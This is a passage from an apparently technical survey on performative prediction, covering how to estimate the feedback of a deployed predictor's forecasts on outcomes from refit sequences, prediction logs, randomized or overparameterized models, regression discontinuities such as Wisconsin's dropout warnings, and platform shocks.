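where the noise has standard deviation σ/√n if each refit uses n loans. Gao and colleagues split the error of each refitted model into two parts: fresh sampling error from the latest batch, and error inherited from earlier rounds, whose mistakes changed the data that arrived later. In this example the inherited part is ε times the previous model's error. Statisticians call such a sequence a first-order autoregression, and they estimate ε by regressing each model on the one before it.

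Once the initial movement towards the stable point has died away, the standard error of this estimate after T rounds is approximately

√((1 − ε²)/T).

For ε = 0.8 and five rounds, the standard error is 0.27. Even if the bank's estimate were exactly right, the approximate 95 percent interval would run from 0.27 to 1.33, so the bank could not tell whether the system settles or diverges.

Neither n nor σ appears in the formula. Ten times as many loans per round would make each forecast more accurate, but the forecasts would also vary less from round to round, and the regression relies on that variation. The two effects cancel, so only more rounds help. The bank needs 36 rounds for 0.8 to lie two standard errors below 1, and 76 rounds for 0.9. With monthly refits, that takes three years and more than six years, respectively. The estimates also tend to be too low, which makes the feedback look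 weaker than it is. A standard approximation of the bias is −(1 + 3ε)/T, which gives −0.09 for ε = 0.8 after 36 rounds.

The early rounds are much more informative if the bank starts far from the stable point, as it does in the worked example. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 1,000 dollars and each round covers 10,000 loans, the noise in each forecast is about 10 dollars. The first five refits then give an estimate of ε with a standard error of about 0.04. But if G is curved, this estimate reflects its slope over the range these refits cover, which may differ from its slope at the stable point.

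### Drift that looks like feedback

This precision depends on μ staying constant. Suppose the forecasts have no influence (ε = 0), but a recession raises the average loss from 1 to 1.8, then to 2.44, and so on towards 5. Each refit reproduces the latest average. The bank would get the same sequence of models with ε = 0.8 and no recession, so it cannot distinguish the two cases from that sequence alone.

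A steady trend is also misleading. If μ rises by c every round, the steps between successive forecasts approach c/(1 − ε), so the ratio of each step to the previous one approaches 1 for any ε between 0 and 1. A bank with hardly any feedback would therefore appear to be close to diverging.

Waiting for more rounds doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose μ fluctuates around a fixed level, each month's deviation is φ times the previous month's plus a new shock, and the samples are large enough to make sampling error negligible. Swapping the values of ε and φ then leaves the statistical pattern of the forecasts unchanged. For example, feedback (ε) of 0.3 with persistence (φ) of 0.8 produces the same pattern as feedback of 0.8 with persistence of 0.3. This is a failure of identification, since even an endless record would not determine ε. Deploying two models side by side would allow a comparison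 within the same economy, but a single sequence of refits doesn't provide one.

Slow reactions cause the opposite error, making the estimate too low. D(θ) is the distribution after people have finished responding. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect this response to take hours for traffic and possibly years for loans. In one model they describe, a fixed share of the environment stays as it was in each period. If only 40 percent of borrowers have adjusted when the bank measures, it will find a ratio of 0.32 when the true ratio is 0.8. The bank can wait for the rest to adjust, but that gives the economy more time to drift.

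### No recorded map

There seem to be no records from other institutions that might make up for the bank's small number of deployments. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has collected a distribution map by deploying a series of real models and recording the data each produced. They give three reasons for this. Such a record would cover only the models someone had tried, which probably would not include a stable one. It would also be tied to one meaning of θ, so the responses to a linear score with ten weights could not serve as the distribution map of a neural network. And collecting it could be very expensive or even unethical, since it means exposing people to models chosen for the experiment.

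Researchers therefore usually take a real but static dataset and add a rule for how people respond, as Perdomo and colleagues did in their credit simulator. Such data can test an estimator of ε, but they cannot show how large ε is among real borrowers. The survey mentions a few studies with real data in which predictions affect outcomes but do not change people's features. Performative prediction was not the main subject of these studies, and their datasets are not public. Rodemann and colleagues had four decades of German labour market records, but they present their case study as an illustration because applying their bounds would require records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable. In part of the study, they simulated which job seekers received training and assumed the training always worked.

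## Predicting from predictions: learning a model's effect from its logs

A bank that refits its model every month has only twelve models a year to compare, but each model makes thousands of different predictions. If two similar borrowers received different forecasts, the difference between their later losses is evidence of the forecasts' effect. The bank can make this comparison within a single deployment, and a recession won't distort it because both borrowers lived through the same economy.

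In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues work out when a model's logs allow such comparisons. Using a deployed model's log, the analyst fits a second model, the meta-model, to predict each person's outcome from their features and the prediction they received. This is ordinary supervised learning with the deployed model's prediction as an extra input.

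### The causal diagram

The diagram behind the method has three arrows. A borrower's features affect the bank's forecast, the features also affect the loss directly, and the forecast affects the loss through the interest rate. In equations,

Ŷ = f(X) and Y = g(X, Ŷ) + noise,

where the features X always come from the same distribution, the noise averages zero, and f may include a random element.

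This diagram restricts performative effects in two ways. First, deployment changes outcomes but never features, which excludes borrowers who rearrange their finances to get a more favorable prediction. Second, a model affects people only through the predictions they receive, so two models that make the same predictions for everyone have the same effect, even if their parameters differ. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls this special case outcome performativity.

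The analyst wants to learn the average outcome for given features and a given prediction, with "do" again marking an intervention:

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

The ordinary relationship between features and outcomes changes whenever the bank changes its model. M stays the same, because a new model changes which forecast a borrower gets but not how a given forecast affects the outcome.

Anyone who knows M can therefore test a new model without deploying it. For each borrower in the log, they compute the forecast the new model would have made, then use M to calculate the expected loss from that forecast and the borrower's features. Averaging over borrowers gives the expected loss per loan under the new model. The same calculation shows which groups of borrowers would do worse.

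### The cost of ignoring predictions

Suppose again that the average outcome is g₁(x) + αŷ, where α is the strength of the effect. If the analyst fits a predictor using only features and outcomes, and the bank then replaces its model f with f′, the predictor is wrong by α(f(x) − f′(x)) for a person with features x.

Let d² be the average of (f(x) − f′(x))² over the population, and let the curvature of the loss in the outcome lie between c and C. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if the analyst's model class contains the right function, the average loss rises by an amount between

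(c/2)α²d² and (C/2)α²d².

For the squared-error loss used earlier, c and C are both 1, so the bounds coincide. With α = 0.8 and forecasts that typically differ by 50 dollars, the predictor's typical extra error is 40 dollars. Doubling the difference between the forecasts quadruples the extra loss. Collecting more data from the old deployment does not reduce the extra loss.

The extra loss is zero when the two models make the same predictions, even if α is large. A predictor can therefore look reliable for years at a stable point and then fail the first time the model changes substantially.

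### Why a deterministic model defeats identification

Recording the predictions is necessary but not enough. Most deployed models are deterministic, so two borrowers with identical features receive identical forecasts, and the log contains no pair of borrowers who differ only in their forecasts.

Let x be a borrower's debt in tens of thousands of dollars, with forecasts and losses in hundreds of dollars, as before. The true average loss is x + 0.8ŷ and the bank's forecast is ŷ = 0.5x, so the average loss in the log is 1.4x. An analyst who fits a′x + α′ŷ to the log can choose any α′ and still match it exactly by setting a′ = 1.4 − 0.5α′. The table gives four such fits for a borrower with x = 2, and what each implies if the bank switches to the forecast ŷ = x.

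| Supposed effect of the forecast, α′ | Supposed effect of debt, a′ | Average loss under the old model | Average loss under the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 (true) | 1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 | 5.6 |

Refitting would settle in one round if α′ were 0 and diverge if it were 2.8. Both values fit the log perfectly, and even a log of a billion loans wouldn't distinguish them.

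Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove this for deterministic models in general. They call M identifiable if every function that satisfies the analyst's assumptions and agrees with M on the observed combinations of features and predictions also agrees with M everywhere else. For a deterministic f, the function h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x)) ignores its second input and still matches the log exactly, but it fails once the bank deploys a model with different predictions.

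In *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders*, Puli, Perotte and Ranganath (2021) study the reverse of this problem. A confounder is a variable that influences both a treatment and its outcome, and in their setting the confounder is a function of the treatment. In their example, any two coefficients that add up to 2 fit the data. They recover the effect by assuming that the outcome depends on the confounder directly and never on the same quantity recomputed from the treatment. The data alone cannot confirm this assumption.

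The log lacks overlap, the condition that similar people received different predictions, which epidemiologists call positivity. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, define it as a non-zero probability of an action for every combination of confounding variables that occurs in the population. They distinguish deterministic positivity, which fails when a rule makes some combination of features and prediction impossible, from stochastic positivity, which fails when a possible combination happens to be missing from the sample. More data may supply a combination that is missing by chance, but not one that a rule excludes.

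### Randomized predictions

The most direct remedy is to add random noise to the predictions. If the noise is independent of everything else about the borrower, then among borrowers with the same features, only the noise determines who gets a higher forecast. The meta-model can then compare their losses and attribute the difference to the forecast.

The noise determines which new models the result covers. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that f's log identifies the outcomes of a new model if, for every borrower, the new model's forecast falls in the range that f could have produced. They call this condition output overlap. Every possible model meets it if the noise can take any value, as with the Laplace noise that some systems add to protect privacy. If the noise is at most 20 dollars, a new model meets the condition only when its forecasts stay within 20 dollars of the current ones.

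Even tiny noise identifies the effect if the log is infinitely long. With n borrowers and a linear effect, the standard error of the estimated α is approximately

σ / (s√n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome noise, and s is the standard deviation of the part of the prediction that the meta-model cannot reproduce from the features. Suppose individual losses vary by 1,000 dollars and the log covers 10,000 loans. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 100 dollars, the standard error is 0.1. With 10 dollars it is 1, which is too large to tell α = 0.8 from no effect or from runaway feedback.

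Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculate how many people a simpler test needs. Their procedure assigns one of two predictions at random, such as "will default" or "will repay", and compares the outcomes of the two groups. They explain why the comparison fails if the model itself chooses the predictions: a useful classifier puts different people into the two groups, so their outcomes would differ even if the predictions had no effect. If the outcome occurs with probability p₀ in one group and p₁ in the other, their formula for the necessary size of each group is

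N = 3.84 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

at the usual 5 percent significance level. For default rates of 10 and 12 percent, N is about 1,880. That number is somewhat optimistic. The formula only brings the expected test statistic up to the threshold for significance, so the test would find the effect about half the time. A bank that wanted an 80 percent chance would need roughly 3,840 borrowers in each group.

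Gower-Winter and Krempl know of no dataset explicitly for studying outcome performativity, so they repurposed logs from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer. For part of its traffic, the site randomly placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a detectable effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52 percent of random samples of 100,000 from the men's data, and in only 9 percent of samples of 10,000. Because the test compares overall averages, it could also miss an effect that raises some people's outcomes and lowers others'.

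Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that banks cannot randomize their forecasts, because this would randomize interest rates, which lending regulations do not currently allow. If a forecast matters only through a later decision, such as whether to grant a discount, randomizing that decision is enough. Noise in the features can also provide randomness. For example, a college may predict a student's performance from a test score, which measures ability imperfectly, so two equally able students can receive different predictions by chance. To use this variation, the analyst must know how the measurement error behaves.

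### A model more complex than the outcome

Deterministic predictions can still reveal their effect if the deployed model contains patterns that the features could not have produced directly. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome that is linear in x and a predictor that is quadratic. In the notation used here, let the average outcome be ax + αŷ and the deployed prediction be

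ŷ = rx + qx².

The analyst fits a′x + α′ŷ. To match the log for every x, the coefficients of x and of x² must agree:

a′ + α′r = a + αr and α′q = αq.

If q is not zero, the second equation gives α′ = α and the first then gives a′ = a, so the solution is unique. If q is zero, the second equation becomes 0 = 0, and any α′ satisfies it.

In the bank's case, changing the forecast from 0.5x to 0.5x + 0.1x² changes the average loss in the log to 1.4x + 0.08x². By assumption, debt itself has only a linear effect on losses, so the x² term must have come from the forecast. Dividing 0.08 by 0.1 gives the forecast's correct effect, 0.8.

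The general result requires the outcome to have the form g₁(x) + αŷ, where g₁ belongs to a known class of functions, such as all linear functions. The deployed f must not be a multiple of any function in that class. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such an f overparameterized, meaning here that it is more complex than the direct effect of the features. A large network that had learned a straight line would not qualify. They think the condition is plausible for modern machine learning models, since there is little reason for the direct effect of the features to have the same shape as the model's irregularities.

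However, the analyst cannot tell from the log whether g₁ is that simple. If forecasts had no influence and debt itself caused losses of 1.4x + 0.08x², the bank would see the same data, and the analyst would report an effect of 0.8 when the true effect was zero. This mistake seems easy to make, because developers usually make a model more complex when they believe the outcome is complex.

Repeated refitting also removes the complexity that the method relies on. With plentiful data, squared-error loss and a flexible model, each refit gives

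fₜ₊₁(x) = g₁(x) + αfₜ(x).

Any part of the model outside the simple class shrinks by a factor α in each round. If refitting converges, the limit is g₁(x)/(1 − α), an exact multiple of g₁, which is the case where identification fails. Suppose this part of the forecasts initially has a standard deviation of 100 dollars and α = 0.8. After ten rounds the standard deviation has fallen to 11 dollars, and the standard error of α in the example above has risen from 0.1 to 0.93. So the log becomes less informative as the model approaches the stable point, where an estimate of α would be most useful as a warning.

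Sampling error keeps the surplus from vanishing completely. If the flexible model has k parameters that g₁ does not need, each refit gives them small random values, which act as weak randomization. Once the system has settled, one round of data gives an estimate of α with a standard error of about √((1 − α²)/k). The same formula applies to a long sequence of refits of a single parameter, except that k is then the number of rounds. For α = 0.8 and k = 100 surplus parameters, the standard error would be 0.06, however many loans each round covered. But the calculation fails if any of the surplus parameters captures a real pattern in borrowers' losses.

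### Discrete predictions

Many systems turn a continuous score into a few labels. Suppose the bank gives every borrower with debt below x = 2 a forecast of 1 and everyone else a forecast of 3. With the same true effects as before, the average loss is 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 just below the cutoff and 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 just above it. Borrowers this close to the cutoff have almost the same debt, so the jump of 1.6 must come from the forecast. The forecast rose by 2, so its effect is again 0.8 per unit.

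Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. On its own, it gives the effect only for borrowers near the cutoff. To estimate the effect for everyone, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the outcome has the separable form g₁(x) + g₂(ŷ), with g₁ smooth. Among borrowers with the same forecast, g₂ is constant, so the change in losses with x gives the slope of g₁. Together, these slopes and the jumps give M for every combination of features and forecasts in use. If nobody has received a forecast of 5, its effect remains unknown unless the analyst also assumes a shape for g₂.

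Separability means that a given change of forecast has the same effect on everyone. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) gives an example that shows how this assumption can fail badly. A person's risk of a bad outcome rises with a feature x and is 38 percent at x = 0, 50 percent at x = ½ and 62 percent at x = 1. A predicted risk above 50 percent triggers an alarm, and staff then intervene and always prevent the outcome. At the cutoff, an alarm therefore reduces the risk by 50 percentage points. An analyst who assumed the same reduction for everyone would calculate that an alarm lowers the risk at x = 0 to −12 percent.

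If nobody accounts for the effect, a model refitted to these records predicts that people with high x are safe, so the alarms stop and the bad outcomes return. Refitting again would bring the alarms back, so the system would alternate between protecting people and leaving them unprotected.

### The Census experiments

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on 195,665 California records from the 2018 Census data, using features such as age, occupation and education to predict income. They kept the real features but simulated the response to predictions, so they knew the true α. In the main experiments, the outcome was a linear function of the features, plus α times the prediction, plus noise with standard deviation 1. They varied α from 0 to 1 and repeated each experiment ten times.

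The training data came from deploying a predictor fitted to the real incomes. The test data came from deploying a very different predictor, fitted after shuffling the incomes at random among people. For each α, the experiment compared two linear models trained on data from the first deployment, one with the prediction as an input and one without. The baseline was a model trained and tested on data from the second deployment.

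In the first experiment the deployed predictor was linear and deterministic, so M was not identifiable. Adding the prediction as an input made extrapolation worse, because the meta-model attributed the entire outcome to the prediction and learned (1 + α)Ŷ. Under the new predictor, the meta-model's error for each person was the full difference between the old and new predictions, regardless of α. The model without the extra input was wrong by only α times that difference. Adding the prediction therefore doubled the extrapolation error at α = 0.5, and at α = 0 it introduced error where the simpler model had none.

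The other three experiments changed how the deployed predictor worked:

- In the randomized case, the predictions included Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.
- In the overparameterized case, the predictor also used squares and products of the features.
- In the discrete case, the predictions took only four values after rounding.

In all three, the model that took the prediction as an input matched the baseline at every α. The error of the model without that input grew with α, as the bounds require.

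Further experiments fixed α at 0.5 and varied the conditions. In one, the direct effect of the features was a small neural network with three hidden units, and the deployed network had between 1 and 13. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that including the prediction helped once the deployed network had more than three. In the randomized setting, even slight noise in the predictions was enough to estimate α, but the simulated outcomes made this easy. With outcome noise of 1 and nearly 200,000 records, prediction noise of 0.1 gives a standard error of about 0.02 for α. Loan outcomes are much noisier relative to any change in forecasts that a bank would accept.

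With 5,000 training records, the error and its variability grew with the distance between the old and new predictors. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend using the method for small updates to the deployed model rather than large ones, and then collecting new data.

They also tested what happens when the analyst assumes the wrong kind of outcome function, using binary predictions and three datasets: Census income, Census travel times and consumer credit. Using the prediction as an input still helped in most cases, and accuracy stayed close to the baseline until the old and new predictors were uncorrelated. It did not help when performativity was very weak, because an accurate prediction correlates with the outcome even without influencing it, and a misspecified meta-model can count this correlation as an effect. A monitor with this bias would report feedback where there was almost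 none.

All these experiments used simulated responses that mostly satisfied the assumptions by construction. They confirm that ordinary regression can recover an identifiable effect from a realistic amount of data. Whether the effect is identifiable in a real bank's log depends on how borrowers behave.

### Spillovers, shifting features and missing records

The diagram rules out spillovers, such as the congestion in the navigation example of Kehrenberg and colleagues. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues examine a simple spillover in which the average outcome is g₁(x) + αŷ + κḡ, where ḡ is the average prediction among the person's neighbours. If neighbours are similar enough to receive the same prediction, then ḡ = ŷ and the meta-model learns the combined effect α + κ. Predicting a new model's effect requires this sum, because deploying the model changes everyone's predictions together. Changing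 one person's prediction at a time would reveal only α. With α = 0.6 and κ = 0.5, someone relying on these individual experiments would expect refitting to settle, but it would diverge because the combined effect is 1.1.

This fix does not work with every source of identification. If the bank adds independent noise to each borrower's forecast, neighbours no longer receive the same prediction, and the noise in one borrower's forecast barely predicts the average forecast around them. The meta-model would then learn α alone. To capture the spillover, the bank would have to give whole neighbourhoods the same random change.

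If people change their features in response to the model, M may still be correct, but the analyst will apply it to the wrong population. The log records borrowers as they were under the old model, and under a new one some may close accounts or move debts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave this case open and say that identification would require further steps.

Unrecorded influences on the prediction can also bias the estimate of its effect. Suppose a loan officer adjusts the forecast after meeting the applicant, and the log omits the officer's impression. Forecasts then vary among borrowers with the same recorded features, but this variation can't be used as if it were random, because the impression may also predict the loss. A hidden common cause of the features and the outcome is less harmful, as long as the forecast depends only on recorded features and independent noise.

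Boeken and colleagues allow hidden causes of that second kind and ask how average outcomes would change if an institution switched a system on or off, or replaced it with a retrained version. They show that their causal diagram alone does not determine the answers unless the institution can randomize deployment. Additional records can help. For example, if a hospital logs each patient's treatment, and the prediction affects patients only through that treatment, data on treatments and outcomes can link the periods with and without the system.

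The most avoidable obstacle is a log that leaves out the model's predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that anyone collecting data on people should also record what the deployed model predicted about them, and note that benchmark datasets rarely include these predictions. If the model is deterministic, an analyst can reconstruct the predictions from the stored features and an archived copy of the model. Predictions with random noise added are the most informative, but they are also the hardest to recover, because the noise is lost unless someone saved it at the time.

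### From the effect of a prediction to ε

Suppose the log has revealed α. For a linear model, it then also gives a bound on the sensitivity ε. Let the bank predict θᵀx, and let each outcome be

y = bᵀx + αθᵀx + noise.

Now change the parameters from θ to θ′ and pair each borrower under the old model with the same borrower under the new one. The features and the noise are the same, and the outcome moves by α(θ − θ′)ᵀx. This pairing gives an upper bound on the Wasserstein-1 distance:

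W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ |α| E|(θ − θ′)ᵀX| ≤ |α| m ‖θ − θ′‖,

where m is the largest value of E|uᵀX| over all directions u of length 1. Hence ε ≤ |α|m. The change in the average outcome also gives a lower bound, ε ≥ |α| ‖E[X]‖. If there is only one feature and it is never negative, the two bounds coincide and ε equals |α| times the feature's mean. With a constant feature of 1, this is the original worked example, where ε and α were both 0.8.

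No finite number of deployments can provide such an upper bound without assumptions. Here the bound comes from assuming that the effect is linear and equally strong for every borrower, including at forecasts no one has received.

But going through ε can waste much of what the log has revealed. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues needs ρ = εβ/γ to be below 1. For squared error and one non-negative feature, the average loss has curvature γ = E[X²]. Even if β counts only movements in the outcome, it equals the largest value of x. Then

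ρ = |α| × E[X] × max(x) / E[X²],

which is never smaller than |α|. Suppose that 99 percent of borrowers have x = 1, that 1 percent have x = 50, and that α = 0.5. Then ρ is 1.43 and the theorem guarantees nothing, although each refit in fact halves the distance to the stable model.

Mofakhami and colleagues measure an update by how much it changes the model's predictions, which avoids the dependence on features. For both linear models and neural networks, the shift in W₁ is at most |α| times the root mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. However, their convergence theorem requires a bound on the χ² divergence, which α alone does not provide.

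For squared error, M itself offers a shorter route. A sufficiently flexible model, refitted to plentiful data, predicts the average outcome that the last model produced:

fₜ₊₁(x) = M(x, fₜ(x)).

If M changes by at most r < 1 per unit of ŷ, then each refit multiplies the distance between any two models' predictions by at most r. This also holds if the bank fits only linear models, because projecting two functions onto a convex class never moves them further apart. An analyst who has learned M can simulate the refits, starting from the current model and putting each round's predictions back into M, to see whether the steps shrink or grow. If they grow, the simulated forecasts will soon leave the range of forecasts that borrowers have received, and the simulation will then depend on the assumed shape of M.

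## Thresholds and past updates as natural experiments

An institution that has never randomized its predictions may still have run experiments by accident. Many schools, hospitals and lenders act on a score only when it crosses a cutoff, so people with almost equal scores on either side of it receive different treatment. Online platforms repeatedly adjust to events outside their control, such as a surge of interest in one kind of video, and the adjustments can remain after the events end.

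### Comparing people at a cutoff

In the example of a bank with two forecasts, the jump in losses at the cutoff gave the forecast's effect. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2026) describes how to estimate such a jump when outcomes are noisy. The analyst keeps only people whose scores are close to the cutoff, fits one line to the outcomes below it and another to those above it, and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. This gap is the effect of crossing the cutoff if average outcomes would otherwise have changed smoothly there.

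One example is a study of 156,028 emergency patients that examined whether the contrast dye used in some CT scans harms the kidneys. Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to order a scan with dye if a blood test exceeded a cutoff. Patients above the cutoff were about 60 years old on average and those below about 50, but the difference was much smaller near the cutoff. Doctors did not always follow the rule, so the design is "fuzzy", and the analyst divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the probability of a scan. The estimated effect on a standard measure of kidney function was −0.4, with a 95 percent interval from −4.9 to 4.0. Even a very large study can be imprecise, because few patients are near the cutoff and doctors do not always follow the rule.

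Evaluating a predictive model this way requires a record of past scores, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that this can mean collecting extra data. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) extends the method to algorithms that base decisions on many variables at once.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. Each year, DEWS estimates the probability that each public school student in grades 5 to 8 will graduate from high school on time, and assigns the student a low, moderate or high risk label. The department recommends, but does not require, that schools attend to high-risk students first. It trains new models every year on the five latest cohorts with known outcomes, which makes DEWS a real case of repeated refitting, with a lag of about five years.

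*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023; FAccT 2025) studied four cohorts of eighth graders, about 215,000 students. Nearly 97 percent of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labeled moderate-risk and under 70 percent of those labeled high-risk. These differences show that DEWS ranks students well, but not that its labels help students.

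The labels depend on the predicted probability of graduating and a margin of error, which is about 0.03 for almost everyone. A student is labeled high risk if the prediction plus the margin is below 0.785, low risk if the prediction minus the margin is above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. The cutoffs for the prediction are therefore near 0.755 and 0.815. The main analysis compared students within 0.01 of each cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

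| Change of label | Students in window | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 0.17 |
| Low to moderate | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 0.38 |

Neither jump is distinguishable from zero. The 75 percent interval for the high-risk label excludes zero, but that would happen one time in four even if the label had no effect. The estimate also varies with the width of the window, from 5.7 points at half the width to 2.4 at double. Students on either side of the cutoff had similar attendance and backgrounds, and their scores did not bunch there, so the main problem seems to be precision. The study would have needed about 7,700 students in the window, or some sixteen cohorts, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points.

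Perdomo, Britton and colleagues conclude that DEWS may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but they cannot rule out that it had no effect. They suggest that schools may lack the guidance and resources to turn a warning into effective help.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also looked for effects away from the cutoffs. Each year's model differs slightly from the last, so similar students in different years may have received different scores. Following a method from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, they tested whether adding the scores as an input improved predictions of who graduates, as it should if the scores affect graduation. It made almost no difference, with a standard measure of ranking accuracy at 0.863 with the scores and 0.862 without. They caution that the yearly changes may not be random enough for this test.

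The test also had little chance of finding an effect of the likely size. About 11 percent of students receive the high-risk label. If the label raised graduation by 5 percentage points for all of them, knowing it would reduce the mean squared error by at most 0.05² × 0.11 × 0.89, or about 0.00025. The 95 percent interval around each model's error was about ±0.002, roughly eight times that.

### From a jump in outcomes to the distribution map

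Suppose the two point estimates are correct. About 6 percent of students get the moderate label, which covers a score range of about 0.06, so roughly 1 percent of students fall in each 0.01 of that range. If a new model lowered every score by 0.01, about 1 percent of students would move from moderate to high risk and another 1 percent from low to moderate. The statewide graduation rate would rise by 1 percent of (4.8 + 2.2) points, or 0.07 points.

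Lowering all scores by one point thus raises graduation by 0.07 points, which is a feedback rate of −0.07. Even the upper ends of both intervals would give a rate of only about −0.19, far below the magnitude of 1 at which repeated refitting would stop converging. This calculation covers only uniform shifts in the scores and effects that work through the labels. It also assumes that helping one student does not reduce the help available to another. If a counsellor has time for only twenty students, giving one more student the high-risk label may push someone else off the list. The comparison at the cutoff would then show a benefit even if the overall graduation rate did not change.

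Farina and Perdomo cite the Wisconsin study as an example of a discontinuous distribution map. The study is weak evidence, since its intervals include zero. As in the earlier school tutoring example, even a real effect at the cutoff would not make the map discontinuous near the deployed model, because the model's scores are spread out.

However, ε covers every permitted model. If the label had a real effect and one of those models gave all students the same score, exactly at a cutoff, ε would be infinite.

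Perdomo, Britton and colleagues propose a simpler system that would rank students only by the characteristics of their schools and districts, which would make such jumps more likely. In their test, 68 percent of the students this system ranked in the riskiest 11 percent graduated, compared with 61 percent for a model that also used individual records. But all students in a district would share one score, so a tiny change to the model or the cutoff could relabel an entire district. If the district had 2 percent of the state's students and the label's effect was 4.8 points, the statewide graduation rate would jump by about 0.1 points. Such a jump can violate the theory's continuity assumption and still be too small to matter to the state.

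### Responses that a cutoff comparison misses

People may also change their behaviour because a cutoff exists, whichever side they end up on. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026), in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, reanalysed an experiment in Malawi that offered some students about ten dollars for an exam score in the top 15 percent. A control group got no offer. Among students who got the offer, a comparison at the cutoff suggested that receiving the award raised later test scores. But students just below the cutoff did worse than control students of the same rank, and this loss was more than twice as large as the gain from the award.

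Imai and colleagues suggest that the demanding target may have discouraged students. Their result assumes that the offer did not change the students' rank order. If that result is right, a comparison at the cutoff gives the wrong sign for the total effect on these students. The distribution map includes both effects, so estimating sensitivity from the jump at the cutoff alone would be misleading.

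When a system scores people repeatedly, researchers face a different problem, which is choosing the score to analyze. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) used each patient's highest score during the hospital stay. They studied an alert among 9,938 patients and found that it was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower rate of escalations, such as transfers to intensive care. In *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Hait (2026) examines the use of maximum scores in general but does not assess the hospital result.

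Suppose a patient's first score just reaches the cutoff and triggers an alert. Treatment then lowers a second score that would otherwise have been higher, so the first score remains the patient's maximum. When patients are grouped by maximum score, the group just above the cutoff therefore includes patients who were about to get worse, while the group just below does not. In one of Hait's examples, where alerts lower some later scores and raise others, a treatment that reduces risk by 4 points appears to increase it by 1. Narrowing the window around the cutoff does not help, but using the first score does, provided that early and late treatment work equally well. The Wisconsin comparison avoids this problem because it uses a single score that precedes the label.

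### Shocks that pass through a platform

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, show that changes over time can identify a platform's effect even if it always follows a deterministic rule. Let xₜ be a user's consumption in week t, such as hours of sport, and uₜ the platform's action, such as the number of sport videos it recommends. Their model is

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ

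uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁).

Here f represents habit, g the effect of recommendations, h the platform's reaction to viewing, and r its tendency to keep its earlier recommendations. The shock ξₜ is everything else that changes viewing that week. The aim is to estimate g(u) − g(u′), the change in average consumption caused by replacing action u′ with u.

The main result needs several assumptions:

- Only the previous week directly affects this week's consumption, and x includes everything other than its own last action that the platform responds to.
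- The effects of habit and recommendations add up, and the four functions stay the same over time.
- Shocks in different weeks are independent of one another and of the starting state.
- In each of the two weeks before the outcome, the shock could have taken any value.
- The platform is responsive. Through r, past consumption can move its next action smoothly to any possible value.

The argument then has four steps.

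1. Compare weeks with the same xₜ₋₁. The new shock ξₜ is independent of the platform's last action, so any systematic difference in xₜ comes from uₜ₋₁.
2. With xₜ₋₁ fixed, a deterministic platform's action uₜ₋₁ can differ only because its previous action uₜ₋₂ differed. The shock ξₜ₋₂ provides such differences by changing what the platform reacted to.
3. The shock ξₜ₋₁ allows the same xₜ₋₁ to follow different histories. Every level of consumption can therefore occur with every action, which is the overlap condition.
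4. Averaging the comparisons over all values of xₜ₋₁ gives the effect.

For example, let f(x) = 0.5x, g(u) = 0.2u, h(x) = x and r(u) = 0.5u. Suppose a user watches 10 hours of sport in each of two weeks, but the platform had recommended 20 videos before the first and 10 before the second. It now recommends 10 + 10 = 20 videos in the first case and 10 + 5 = 15 in the second. A week later, the user watches an average of 9 hours in the first case and 8 in the second. Five more videos produced one more hour of viewing, so the estimated effect is 0.2 hours per video, which matches g.

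If the platform ignored its earlier recommendations, it would recommend 10 videos both times, leaving nothing to compare. Cheng and colleagues describe a recommender that learns by gradient descent, so its new action is a weighted average of its old action and the one that best fits the latest data. The method works unless the weight on the latest data is 0 or 1. A weight of 1 is a complete refit, as in repeated risk minimization, so a bank that refits from scratch every month can't use the method unless it already knows how losses carry over from one month to the next.

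The assumption of independent shocks is also strong. The persistent recession described earlier, which made drift look like feedback, would violate it, as would a sports tournament that raises viewing for a month.

### Estimators and experiments

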